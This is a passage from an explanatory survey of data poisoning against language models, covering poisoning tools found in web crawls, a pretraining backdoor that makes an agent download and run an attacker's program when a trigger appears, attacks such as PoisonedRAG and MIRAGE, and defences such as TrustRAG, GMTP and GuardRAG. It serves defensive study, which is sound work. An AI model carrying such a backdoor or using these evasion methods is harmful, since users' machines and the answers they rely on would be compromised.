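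Three of the researchers checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand. They looked for functions that don't exist, misuse of real ones, false facts and broken logic, and found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. One program saved a value as empty exactly when there was something to save. One news story covered a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros. The annotators agreed closely, but they didn't audit any genuine code or documentation, so the study doesn't measure how much worse the output is than genuine material.

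For code, the researchers used the filtering pipeline behind StarCoder2, a programming model. It kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Filtering barely changed the defect rate among the audited programs, which fell from 66.5% to 65.2%. The pipeline removes files with problems such as near-duplication, automatic generation and very long lines. Poison Fountain's code has none of these problems, and 99.7% of it is syntactically valid.

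For text, they used the pipelines of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, a dataset whose pipeline ends with a strict learned classifier. The table gives the percentage of documents that each pipeline kept.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
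| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8 | 79.6 | 1.2 |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Iocaine | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

FineWeb's pipeline seems to stop most of the Poison Fountain text, but 97.2% of the removals came from a single rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter. Technical documentation is full of numbers and symbols, so the rule also removes genuine documentation. FineWeb kept a smaller share of the genuine documentation (0.3%) than of the Poison Fountain text written in the same style (1.6%). DCLM's result is even weaker evidence of poison detection, because that pipeline rejected almost everything, including nearly 99% of the text that FineWeb had already accepted.

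Poison Fountain also survived the FineWeb and C4 filters at a higher rate than unfiltered web pages, but mainly because most of the unfiltered pages aren't in English. Of the unfiltered pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4.

A perplexity filter wouldn't have helped against Poison Fountain, because its text was more predictable than clean text, with a median perplexity of 31 compared with 42 for FineWeb. Poisoned text was also more predictable than clean text in Wu, Hong and colleagues' tests. A perplexity filter did work on Nepenthes. After the researchers stripped the HTML tags, only 1.2% of its book-trained pages passed. That filter could detect incoherent text but not fluent errors, and none of the four pipelines includes a perplexity filter.

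The learned classifiers did no better at recognising errors. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored Poison Fountain text slightly higher on average for educational value than ordinary FineWeb text. DCLM's classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of English pages from the unfiltered crawl. It also approved 89.7% of Iocaine's output, which has no article text. Earlier steps in the DCLM pipeline had to catch those pages.

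Form alone can determine whether nonsense passes FineWeb's filters. The filters kept 69.1% of the archived pages from another tarpit, built by a blogger. Zhang and colleagues recreated that tarpit's page format and filled it with text from a word-by-word generator like the one in Nepenthes. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of these pages when the paragraphs ended with punctuation and 16.4% when they didn't, although the text was equally nonsensical in both versions.

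### Three published attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tested poison from three published attacks shown to work, because nobody has shown that Poison Fountain's output harms a model. One attack plants a rare word in film reviews to fool a classifier. Another makes a programming assistant suggest insecure code, and the third makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. The researchers ran each poisoned record and its clean original through the same filters and compared how many of each passed.

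Survival rates for poisoned and clean text never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned text sometimes survived more often. In the chatbot attack, fluent answers replaced brief refusals, which the filters often rejected as too short. The rare word in the film reviews reduced survival by 3.4 points when the researchers applied the individual filters in sequence, entirely because of the perplexity filter. Under the three text pipelines, the poisoned reviews survived exactly as often as the clean ones.

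These records are film reviews, programs and chat answers, some of which a developer would normally use for fine-tuning. The test therefore shows how the filters respond to known poison and doesn't measure how often such attacks would get through a real pretraining run.

### What has already reached the archives

Zhang and colleagues identified eight public websites that Reddit users had described as serving the output of such tools. Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 had stored 564 distinct documents of this output from three of the sites: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites themselves, so the count doesn't show that other people's installations have had any effect.

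A page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a training set. FineWeb ends in mid-2025, before the Poison Fountain captures, but Common Crawl had already stored 53 Nepenthes pages by then. Two of the crawls had captured 36 of those pages, and the researchers found one when they searched the FineWeb documents from those crawls. That is close to the rate in their reproduced pipeline, which kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages. The page is obvious nonsense about the Red Sox, the Dutch and Las Vegas, but the language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

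One page of nonsense among hundreds of millions of documents is very unlikely to matter. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments all taught the model the same response to the same trigger, so even the 564 documents are not comparable to them. Every confirmed Poison Fountain defect appeared only once in the 2,000 documents the researchers collected. Errors that don't repeat might make a model slightly less accurate, but they are unlikely to teach it a particular falsehood.

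Zhang and colleagues didn't train any model on the output, so its effect is unknown. They also had no access to AI companies' private pipelines, which may contain stricter checks. The result for code depends on someone uploading Poison Fountain programs to public repositories, because StarCoder2's data comes from those repositories, not web pages.

### A backdoor stated in ordinary prose

The poisoned data in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does repeat one lesson. The paper tested whether pretraining data could plant a backdoor in an agent, a model that carries out actions, in this case by typing commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program the attacker chose.

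One study pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. In the more effective design, the poisoned documents looked like forum answers, manuals or notes on software changes, and stated as fact that the trigger called for a particular command. The trigger was either a string of rare symbols or any file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path can occur naturally in a user's request.

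After pretraining, the researchers trained the models further using only clean data, as the developers of a real agent would. They fine-tuned the models on examples, then on preferences between answers, and finally with rewards for completing tasks. This did not remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command for 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The smallest model did so for 13.1%, so the attack grew stronger with size. With the rare symbols as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. The poisoned models practically never issued the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on normal tasks.

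In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. A chance of about 8% per attempt would produce a figure of 92.7%. An 8% chance is still serious for an agent that many people use every day.

The effect of poisoned pretraining data doesn't always last through later training. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another by poisoning 0.1% of tokens, the same share as in the earlier study. Their largest model's preference shifted by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but the shift was less than 3 points after fine-tuning, and larger models retained less of the effect. The earlier study found the opposite trend with model size, but it planted a different behaviour and measured it differently, so the reason for the disagreement isn't clear.

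Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need near-perfect recall, because a tiny amount of poison is enough and larger models are more vulnerable to the same share. In their experiments, a 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents. A filter that caught 99.5% of them would leave 2,500. In a single run with that many poisoned documents and the rare-symbol trigger, the finished agent still issued the command for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% with all 500,000.

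They also expect anomaly filters to find little in documents that look like ordinary technical writing. They didn't test this, because they added the poison to FineWeb after its filters had run. The documents may be easier to find as a group than one at a time, since they all contain the same command with the same web address. A program that counted how often obscure addresses recur might detect half a million copies, though 2,500 would be less conspicuous. Planting half a million documents would also be hard, since it would take nearly 400 million attempts at the rate Graf and colleagues found.

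### Checking the content or its source

Wrong code should be easier to check than wrong text because a computer can run it, but the simplest checks don't help much. Only 3.0% of Poison Fountain programs referred to outside code that the researchers couldn't find, compared with 10.0% in The Stack, a large collection of real code. When Zhang and colleagues listed the names in half of The Stack and flagged any name not on the list, they flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half. Running a program against tests could reveal the kind of reversed logic they found by hand, but only if somebody has written down what the program is supposed to do.

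They also asked six language models to look for the same defects as the human annotators. The models' agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. GPT-5.4-mini's estimate of the overall defect rate was close to the annotators' (64.6% versus 68.0%), but it often flagged different documents. The models had the most trouble finding errors that require reading the whole document. Stronger models would probably do better but cost more per page.

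A fact-checker can't verify some claims because there is nothing to compare them to. If a document says that a company's servers need a certain command, for example, an outsider usually can't find out whether that is true. A checker strict enough to reject every claim it can't verify would also reject a great deal of honest technical writing.

Checking provenance avoids the need to judge the content. Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of every image in a dataset, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Checking downloads against these hashes would stop an attacker who buys an expired domain from swapping in new images. But when they checked 2.9 million images that were still online five years after one dataset was first downloaded, only 1.1 million matched the originals. They had found no sign of this attack, and most of the mismatched images had probably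 changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. The check would still discard every mismatched image, or 62% of those available.

Delaying the use of new data is more practical where people review the content. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if Wikipedia held back each snapshot for a day, editors would have time to undo 90% of the vandalism they eventually revert, compared with 50% after five minutes. Common Crawl has no such editors and no trusted earlier version of each page for comparison.

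For the open web, Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text and flagging pages where new comments appear between crawls. Zhang and colleagues suggest using public reports of sites that run poisoning tools, which would have identified all three sites they found in Common Crawl. A domain's reputation is a weaker guide, because a planted comment can appear on an otherwise trustworthy site.

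## Documents that are too similar: screening retrieval collections

A document planted in a retrieval collection has no effect until the *retriever*, the program that searches the collection, returns it in response to a question. The retriever turns the question into an embedding and returns the documents with the most similar embeddings, often the top five or ten. A planted document's embedding must therefore be similar enough to the question's to rank among those few, and its text must lead the language model to the attacker's answer.

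In 2024, Zou and colleagues built PoisonedRAG, an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which look documents up before answering. Each planted document contains one piece of text that makes it easy to retrieve and another that states the false answer. A language model writes the false answer for the attacker as a fluent passage. To make the document easy to retrieve, an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can paste in the target question. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can start with filler tokens and replace them one by one with tokens that raise the document's similarity to the question, which produces gibberish such as "approved sweaters none cheerleading champaign".

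In the main result, as summarised in *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the attack succeeded roughly 90% of the time with five planted documents per question in a collection of millions, a poison rate of about 0.0002%. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, repeated the gibberish version on 200 questions from each of three standard question sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and it succeeded on 70% to 90% of them. With Contriever, one of their two retrievers, all 1,000 planted documents reached the top ten.

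### Close to the question and to each other

Documents written for one question have to lie near that question, so they also tend to lie near one another, and they all make the same claim. They are anomalous because they are too similar, so a filter that looks for records far from the rest would miss them.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, measured this for three attacks on 100 questions from each of the same three sets. They scaled every embedding to length 1, which ties distance directly to cosine similarity:

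d(a, b) = √(2 − 2 cos(a, b))

For the version of PoisonedRAG that doesn't need a copy of the retriever, the average distance on HotpotQA was 0.35 between two planted documents (equivalent to a cosine similarity of about 0.94), 0.65 between two benign ones (about 0.79), and 0.74 between a planted document and a benign one (about 0.73). Across all the attacks, the planted documents were closer to each other than to the benign ones in 896 of 900 cases. The four exceptions all came from the gibberish version of PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO.

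The figure of 896 shows that planted documents nearly always form a group. A filter can use this to identify them only if legitimate documents don't form similar groups, which the count doesn't measure. Several legitimate pages about the same fact would probably also lie closer to each other than to the other results.

Attacks that paste the user's question into a planted document can be detected even more simply. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed any retrieved document that contained the question almost word for word. This kept the success rates of PoisonedRAG and two other attacks below 12% in every test. Honest documents rarely repeat a whole question, so the check should remove few of them. But an attacker can avoid it by rewording the question.

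### Screening at entry, at retrieval and at reading

A filter could score each document once, as it enters the collection, so no user has to wait for the check. But nobody knows yet which questions users will ask, so the filter can't measure how close a document is to its target question. Planted documents are also extremely rare at this stage. The collection for Natural Questions holds about 2.7 million documents. If five of them were planted, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 27,000 clean documents.

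In a search for the target question, the same five documents may make up half of the top ten results. At the same false-positive rate, the filter would remove one clean document per 20 such searches.

A defender who wants to screen at entry can try out many likely questions, such as past searches, and count for each document

N_k(d) = the number of test questions that have d among their k most similar documents

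A document with an abnormally high count is a *hub*. Some hubs occur naturally, because in embeddings with hundreds of numbers, a few vectors end up near unusually many others. A planted document meant to come up for many different questions has to be a hub for those questions.

Data from Kim and colleagues show how extreme this can be. Their tests included Phantom, an attack in which five planted documents targeted every question containing the word "iPhone". They added that word to 200 questions. With Contriever on Natural Questions, the five documents filled 964 of the 1,000 places open to them, so each was retrieved for an average of about 193 questions. A hub count over those questions would expose the documents immediately, but they might not be retrieved at all for questions that never mention iPhones. The count would also miss PoisonedRAG, because each of its documents targets a single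 question, and it would flag a genuine overview page that helps with hundreds of questions.

Defenders can also screen documents after retrieval, just before the model reads them. Giri and colleagues' program scores the documents on signals such as instructions to the model, contradictions between documents, and distance from the centre of the retrieved group. It then compares the finished answer with the documents. It caught every poisoned sample with an added instruction, 53% of those with an added contradiction, 20% of those with subtle rewording, and none with a swapped name or number. Each figure comes from only about 15 poisoned samples. Changing one number in a genuine document leaves its embedding almost the same, so the document is neither unusually distant from the others nor unusually close to them.

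Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measure the model's *attention* as it answers, meaning the internal weights that govern how much each earlier token influences the next one. For each document, they add up the attention it receives, divide by its length, and convert the results into shares of the total. They then compute the entropy of these shares, as GradSentry does with singular values, but don't scale it to run from 0 to 1. With five documents, equal shares give an entropy of 1.61, whereas one share of 80% and four of 5% give 0.78. Planted documents received more attention, which lowered the entropy. When two of the five documents were planted, a linear classifier trained on this and similar measures had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93 with ten sampled answers per question, and 0.80 to 0.88 with one. The questions needed facts from several documents, which would spread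 the attention in clean cases. When a single honest document contains the whole answer, attention might concentrate on it in the same way.

### TrustRAG

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, combine a clustering filter with a check by the language model. Steps 1 to 3 below form the first stage, and steps 4 to 6 the second:

1. Embed the retrieved documents and split them into two clusters with k-means.
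2. Treat a cluster as suspicious if its members are unusually similar.
3. Compare the wording inside the cluster using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the wording overlaps heavily, remove the cluster.
4. Have the language model write down what it already knows about the question.
5. Have it compare this with the remaining documents, group the consistent information, and discard whatever conflicts or is irrelevant.
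6. Have it answer from whichever source seems more reliable, its own knowledge or the documents.

If a cluster contains one planted document among legitimate ones, removing the whole cluster would lose the legitimate documents. The wording check prevents this, so by design the first stage leaves a lone planted document for the second stage.

The results for single planted documents reflect this. With Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, PoisonedRAG succeeded 68% of the time on HotpotQA without a defence, 54% with the first stage alone, and 13% with both. On MS MARCO the figures were 43%, 44% and 12%. The second stage, which asks the model what it already knows, accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction on HotpotQA and all of it on MS MARCO.

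Ignoring the retrieved documents works well when the model already knows the answer. On Natural Questions, Mistral Nemo answered 70% of questions correctly with no documents and 69% with them. Jung and colleagues tested the opposite case with NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events, whose answers the model doesn't know. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%.

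Kim and colleagues found a large loss on ordinary questions too. With five planted documents per question, TrustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to between 10% and 17%. But without an attack, it lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 59.5% to 36.0% with DPR, their other retriever. Zhou and colleagues had reported no loss on that question set with Mistral Nemo. Kim and colleagues used the older and smaller Llama 2 7B, which can probably answer fewer of the questions without retrieved documents and may be worse at weighing sources.

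### GMTP

Kim and colleagues' own method, GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability), examines each retrieved document separately. It finds the tokens that do most to make the document similar to the question, then checks whether they fit the surrounding text:

1. Compute the gradient of the similarity score with respect to each token's embedding. A large gradient means that changing the token would change the similarity a great deal.
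2. Keep the tokens with above-average gradients, up to a maximum of ten.
3. Hide each of these in turn and have BERT, a small language model, estimate the probability of the hidden token from the words around it.
4. Average the five lowest probabilities. Remove the document if the result is below a threshold.

The threshold is one tenth of the average score for documents known to be relevant. On Natural Questions with DPR, that average was 0.225, so the threshold was 0.0225. For PoisonedRAG documents, the five lowest probabilities averaged about 0.0002.

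GMTP therefore uses similarity to decide where to look and improbability to decide what to remove. This gives it an advantage over perplexity, which averages over the whole text and can dilute the effect of a few odd tokens. Kim and colleagues compared the two on PoisonedRAG, Phantom and AdvDecoding, an attack that picks more natural tokens. A perplexity filter caught nearly all the poisoned documents from PoisonedRAG and Phantom but only 2% to 87% of those from AdvDecoding, depending on the retriever and the questions. GMTP caught at least 96% in every case. With GMTP, no attack succeeded more than 10% of the time.

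GMTP flagged between 2% and 5% of clean documents, but search quality sometimes fell by more than that suggests. Kim and colleagues measured search quality with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. On MS MARCO, nDCG fell by 23% to 33% with no attack, though the loss on the other question sets was smaller. Removing 5% of documents at random should lower nDCG by only about 5%, so GMTP probably removes relevant documents more often than irrelevant ones. The words that connect a document to a question are often rare names, which BERT would also predict poorly.

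GMTP depends on the attacker adding unnatural tokens. When Kim and colleagues cut PoisonedRAG's added tokens from 30 to one, GMTP caught only 50% to 70% of the planted documents that were retrieved. The change also weakened the attack. With the DPR retriever, the number of planted documents in the top ten fell from 773–903 out of 1,000 to 177–396. Kim and colleagues expect GMTP to have trouble with falsehoods written in ordinary language, but they didn't test this. GMTP may have the same trouble with a pasted question, since that is also ordinary language.

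### GuardRAG

Jiao and colleagues' GuardRAG looks only for groups:

1. Retrieve ten documents instead of five. If two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, keep only the higher-ranked one.
2. Find each document's distance to its nearest neighbour and sort these distances. Set the clustering threshold at the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive values. If the midpoint is above about 0.70, don't form any clusters.
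3. Start with every document alone and keep merging the two closest clusters until the average distance between them exceeds the threshold. This is *hierarchical clustering*, and unlike k-means it doesn't force the documents into two groups.
4. Score every cluster that has at least three members, and remove the one with the highest score.

For a cluster of n documents, the score is

cos(question, centroid) × log(n + 1) / (average distance to the centroid)

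so a cluster scores highly if it is close to the question, large and tight.

One test question asked what title an international football body voted to give Peter Schmeichel in 1992. Five planted documents gave "World's Best Defender" instead of the correct "World's Best Goalkeeper". The planted documents had nearest-neighbour distances of 0.32 to 0.36, while the other five documents had distances of 0.61 to 0.95. A cutoff at the midpoint of the gap, 0.49, put exactly the five planted documents into one cluster.

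With five planted documents per question, GuardRAG removed 87% to 100% of those that the retriever returned and at most 10% of the benign ones. On Llama 2 13B, it reduced the success rate of the black-box version of PoisonedRAG from 77–87% to 2–8%. GuardRAG was weakest against the gibberish version on MS MARCO, where the attack still succeeded 16% of the time on average over six models. This combination also produced all four exceptions to the 896.

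Retrieving extra documents mainly improves accuracy. In a test on HotpotQA with three planted documents, clustering the top five documents reduced the attack's success rate to 8%, but only 60% of answers were correct. Clustering the top ten reduced the success rate to 3% and raised accuracy to 86%, because enough clean documents remained to answer from.

Jiao and colleagues also tried to defeat their own filter, GuardRAG. Writing the five planted documents as two different groups barely helped the attacker, who succeeded 6% of the time. When the attacker used GuardRAG's feedback to choose documents, the filter caught 72% of them and the attack succeeded 23% of the time. The study compares GuardRAG with three other defences but not with TrustRAG or GMTP.

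### Five documents by hand

Suppose a search returns five documents. An attacker planted A and B, and the rest are honest. The table gives invented cosine similarities.

| | Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (planted) | 0.90 | | | | |
| B (planted) | 0.88 | 0.95 | | | |
| C (honest) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | | |
| D (honest) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.72 | |
| E (honest) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

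An outlier filter would remove E first and A last, the reverse of the correct order. A has the highest average similarity to the other four documents, at 0.75, and E has the lowest, at 0.65.

K-means puts A and B in one cluster, with a similarity of 0.95, and the legitimate documents in the other, with an average similarity of 0.67. TrustRAG would remove A and B if their wording also overlaps. For GuardRAG, the nearest-neighbour distances are 0.32, 0.32, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.82, so the threshold is 0.53. GuardRAG finds the same pair but keeps it, because a cluster needs at least three members. It would remove A and B only if its wider search found a third planted document close to them.

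The next table shows what the two clustering filters would remove in this case and in three harder ones.

| Retrieved documents | TrustRAG, first stage | GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Two planted, three honest | The two planted | Nothing |
| One planted, four honest | Nothing | Nothing |
| Four planted, one honest | The four planted | The four planted |
| Four honest with the same fact, one other | The four, if worded alike | The four |

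In the case with one planted document, B is genuine and has a similarity of 0.68 to each of the others. The most similar pair is now C and D, at 0.72, and neither filter finds a tight group. GuardRAG forms no clusters because the midpoint of its largest gap, 0.76, is above its limit. TrustRAG still has its second stage, but GuardRAG has no other check.

If four of the five documents are planted, with similarities of 0.95 to each other and 0.66 to E, both filters still work because they look for the tight group rather than the smaller one. Defences that rely on the majority do badly here. RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately and keeps the keywords that recur, but in Kim and colleagues' tests PoisonedRAG still succeeded against it 46% to 86% of the time. If all five are planted, removing them leaves TrustRAG with only the model's own knowledge, while GuardRAG's wider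 search might bring in some legitimate documents.

If those four similar documents were instead honest accounts of one true fact, their similarities would be the same, so any filter that uses only similarities would still remove all four. This could happen often in a collection of standard contracts or drug leaflets. TrustRAG's wording check would keep accounts written independently, but not copies of one press release.

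When Jiao and colleagues added near-identical copies of correct passages, accuracy stayed at 90%, because GuardRAG removes the copies before clustering the documents. When they added paraphrases instead, GuardRAG removed an average of 3.6 documents per question as a suspicious cluster, and accuracy fell to 72%.

Planted and honest documents can also end up in the same cluster. For a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, five planted documents named Montgomery and four honest ones supported Lehigh, the right answer. The threshold was 0.697, just under the limit, and GuardRAG removed all nine, leaving only an apartment listing. The model still answered correctly, presumably from memory.

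GMTP doesn't compare documents with each other, so the number of copies doesn't affect its results. In all three cases with poison, it would probably remove planted documents that contain gibberish and keep those that contain a pasted question. It would also keep most honest documents that agree with each other.

### One fluent document for unknown questions

The clustering filters detect groups of similar documents, and GMTP detects unnatural tokens. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants a single fluent document, so it produces neither signal. The attacker doesn't know what users will ask. In tests on biomedical questions, the document was among the top five retrieved for 75.7% of questions. When it was, the answer repeated the false claim 78.3% of the time, so the attack worked on about 59% of all questions.

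A perplexity filter couldn't distinguish MIRAGE's documents from benign ones. The median log perplexity was about 1.0 for both, compared with nearly 5.0 for GCG, an attack that adds gibberish. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, classify documents as benign or poisoned. It flagged every GCG document, only 2.6% of MIRAGE documents, and no benign ones.

The same detector caught only 1.1% of PoisonedRAG documents with the question pasted in, so its failure isn't specific to MIRAGE. It seems to react to broken language and explicit instructions, and does little against a well-written false claim. TrustRAG's second stage might catch such a claim if the model can answer the question correctly without retrieval, but developers often add retrieval for questions the model can't answer on its own.

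## False positives and the loss of rare genuine records

Several of the retrieval filters removed useful documents even when nobody had attacked the collection. These losses are relevant to premise 3, which requires poison to differ from clean data more than clean records differ from one another. If that premise fails, a threshold low enough to catch the poison also catches unusual genuine records. When poison is rare, even a small overlap can mean losing many genuine records for each poisoned one caught.

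### How rare poison lowers precision

Precision depends on the poison rate as well as on the filter. If π is the poison rate, r the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a billion web pages include 250 poisoned ones, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor. A filter with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 248 of them, along with 10 million clean pages, or roughly 40,000 clean pages for each poisoned one. The false-positive rate would have to be about one in four million for half of the flagged pages to be poisoned.

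Now suppose a fine-tuning dataset of 50,000 records includes 500 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned records but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It flags 450 poisoned records and 2,475 clean ones, so its precision is about 15%. This filter has a worse detection rate and a worse false-positive rate than the first, but its precision is about 6,000 times higher because the share of poisoned records is 40,000 times higher. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the records from unpoisoned single-source datasets, so a 5% false-positive rate isn't pessimistic.

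### Reviewing flagged records or deleting them

Whether people can feasibly review every flagged record depends on precision. At 30 seconds each, the 2,925 flagged fine-tuning records would take one person about 24 hours. The 10 million web pages would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Reviewers also have to recognise the poison, which is difficult with clean-label images and well-written false statements.

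Human reviewers can disagree with a filter about most of what it flags. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, had two linguistics students review 500 sentences from Common Crawl. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that four common pretraining filters flagged. These filters look for hateful or sexual language, not poison. The researchers also deliberately picked many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure doesn't show how often the filters are wrong in ordinary use. The students agreed only moderately with each other, after correcting for chance.

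If a program deletes whatever it flags, low precision creates no extra work. Deleting 10 million random pages out of a billion would probably make almost no difference to a model. The harm depends on which clean records are deleted and what the model would have learned from them.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how deleting web text in bulk affects model performance. They made five filtered versions of about 670 million tokens of Common Crawl text, keeping between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They then trained models of several sizes on the full text and on each filtered version, passing over the same data many times. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, training on any of four filtered versions worked better than training on the full text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the full text,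 even though the test text came from two cleaned web datasets and one synthetic dataset, which should have favoured filtering.

The filtered versions were much smaller than the original, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing particular kinds of text from the effect of having less text. It also doesn't test poisoned data, and Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct harmful data, such as falsehoods that look identical to high-quality text. Still, their result weakens one excuse for a high false-positive rate, that the deleted pages were useless.

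### Why the losses fall on rare records

An anomaly filter's false positives are the clean records that least resemble the reference set, so the clean records lost are mainly of rare kinds.

A filter's overall false-positive rate can hide the loss of rare genuine records. Suppose 1% of the clean records are in a regional dialect, and the filter flags half of those and 4.5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is about 5%, roughly what it would be if the filter flagged 5% of each group.

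In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argued that the main obstacle to an accurate model is a shortage of examples of rare and atypical cases, which is why losing genuine ones can matter. Many datasets have a few common kinds of record and a long tail of rare ones, and the model may have only one example of some rare kinds to learn from.

Feldman says that a model has *memorised* the label of a record if it gives the right label after training on the full dataset but probably wouldn't have done so without that record. For a record with content x and label y, the degree of memorisation is

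P(a model trained on all the data predicts y for x) − P(a model trained without the record predicts y for x)

The result is close to 1 if the model needs that very record to get the answer right.

Suppose a classifier is trained on 10,000 bird photos that include one example each of 2,000 rare kinds of picture, such as one species seen from behind in snow. Each kind makes up one in 10,000 of the photos the classifier will later be used on. Losing any one example hardly matters, but together these kinds account for 20% of those later photos. A filter that removed the 2,000 oddest training photos could therefore make the classifier unreliable on that 20%.

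In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang tested the argument. Some of the training images that their networks memorised were outliers or mislabelled, but others significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

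*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, notes that it isn't clear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. It adds that memorisation can make a model worse if many of the labels are wrong. A filter that removed mislabelled records from such a dataset could improve the model even if it caught no poison.

Removing mislabelled records without also removing useful rare ones is difficult. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, compares records by *self-influence*, which is how much a record changes the model's answer on that same record. Useful rare records and useless or mislabelled ones both have high self-influence, so this measure can't distinguish them. The useful ones do more to improve the model's answers on other records, but to measure that, a defender needs test examples of the same rare kind, which are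 also scarce.

Average scores may not show the damage from losing rare genuine records. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on an open image-and-text dataset, cites a 2024 finding that keeping only English image-text pairs raised scores on benchmarks centred on Western countries but harmed performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

### Whose writing web filters remove

The best measurements of whose writing is lost come from filters meant to remove offensive or low-quality web text. An early one, used to build the C4 dataset, removed any page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without the list. The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. When the researchers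 sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

A word list flags the same words however common they are, so it isn't an anomaly score. GPT-3's quality filter, which scores pages by their resemblance to edited writing, is closer to one. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

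Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score was about 7 points out of 100 lower in an entirely rural county than in an entirely urban one. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. But the filter gave similar scores to news sites with good and bad records for accuracy. It penalised some students' writing without catching unreliable news, so it is poorly suited to a defender worried about fluent falsehoods.

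Recent measurements of other filters show a similar pattern. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web texts that a classifier had labelled African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts labelled African American Language. Across the public pretraining datasets they examined, the share of documents with this label ranged from 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu.

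However, the classifier's labels are unreliable. Three native speakers checked C4 texts that the classifier had assigned to the dialect with at least 90% confidence, and found recognisable features of the dialect in only 23% of them. Many of the wrongly labelled documents were lists of search terms and artists' names. Dodge and colleagues relied on the same classifier, so some of the documents counted in their 42% may have been lists like these, which a filter should remove.

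Which group loses more records also depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on web text that mentioned identifiable people. A blocklist of mostly sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality filter that used popular web articles as its reference removed 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of those of Western men, yet it kept 69% of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful.

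Few of these studies trained models to measure the effect of losing genuine records. *SLAyiNG* (2025) comes closer by testing how well a language model with a billion parameters predicted sentences containing queer slang. The model's performance was related to the sentences' quality scores but not significantly to their toxicity scores. The paper suggests that quality filters may have removed text the model needed. Alternatively, some sentences may both get low quality scores and be hard to predict because they are unusual.

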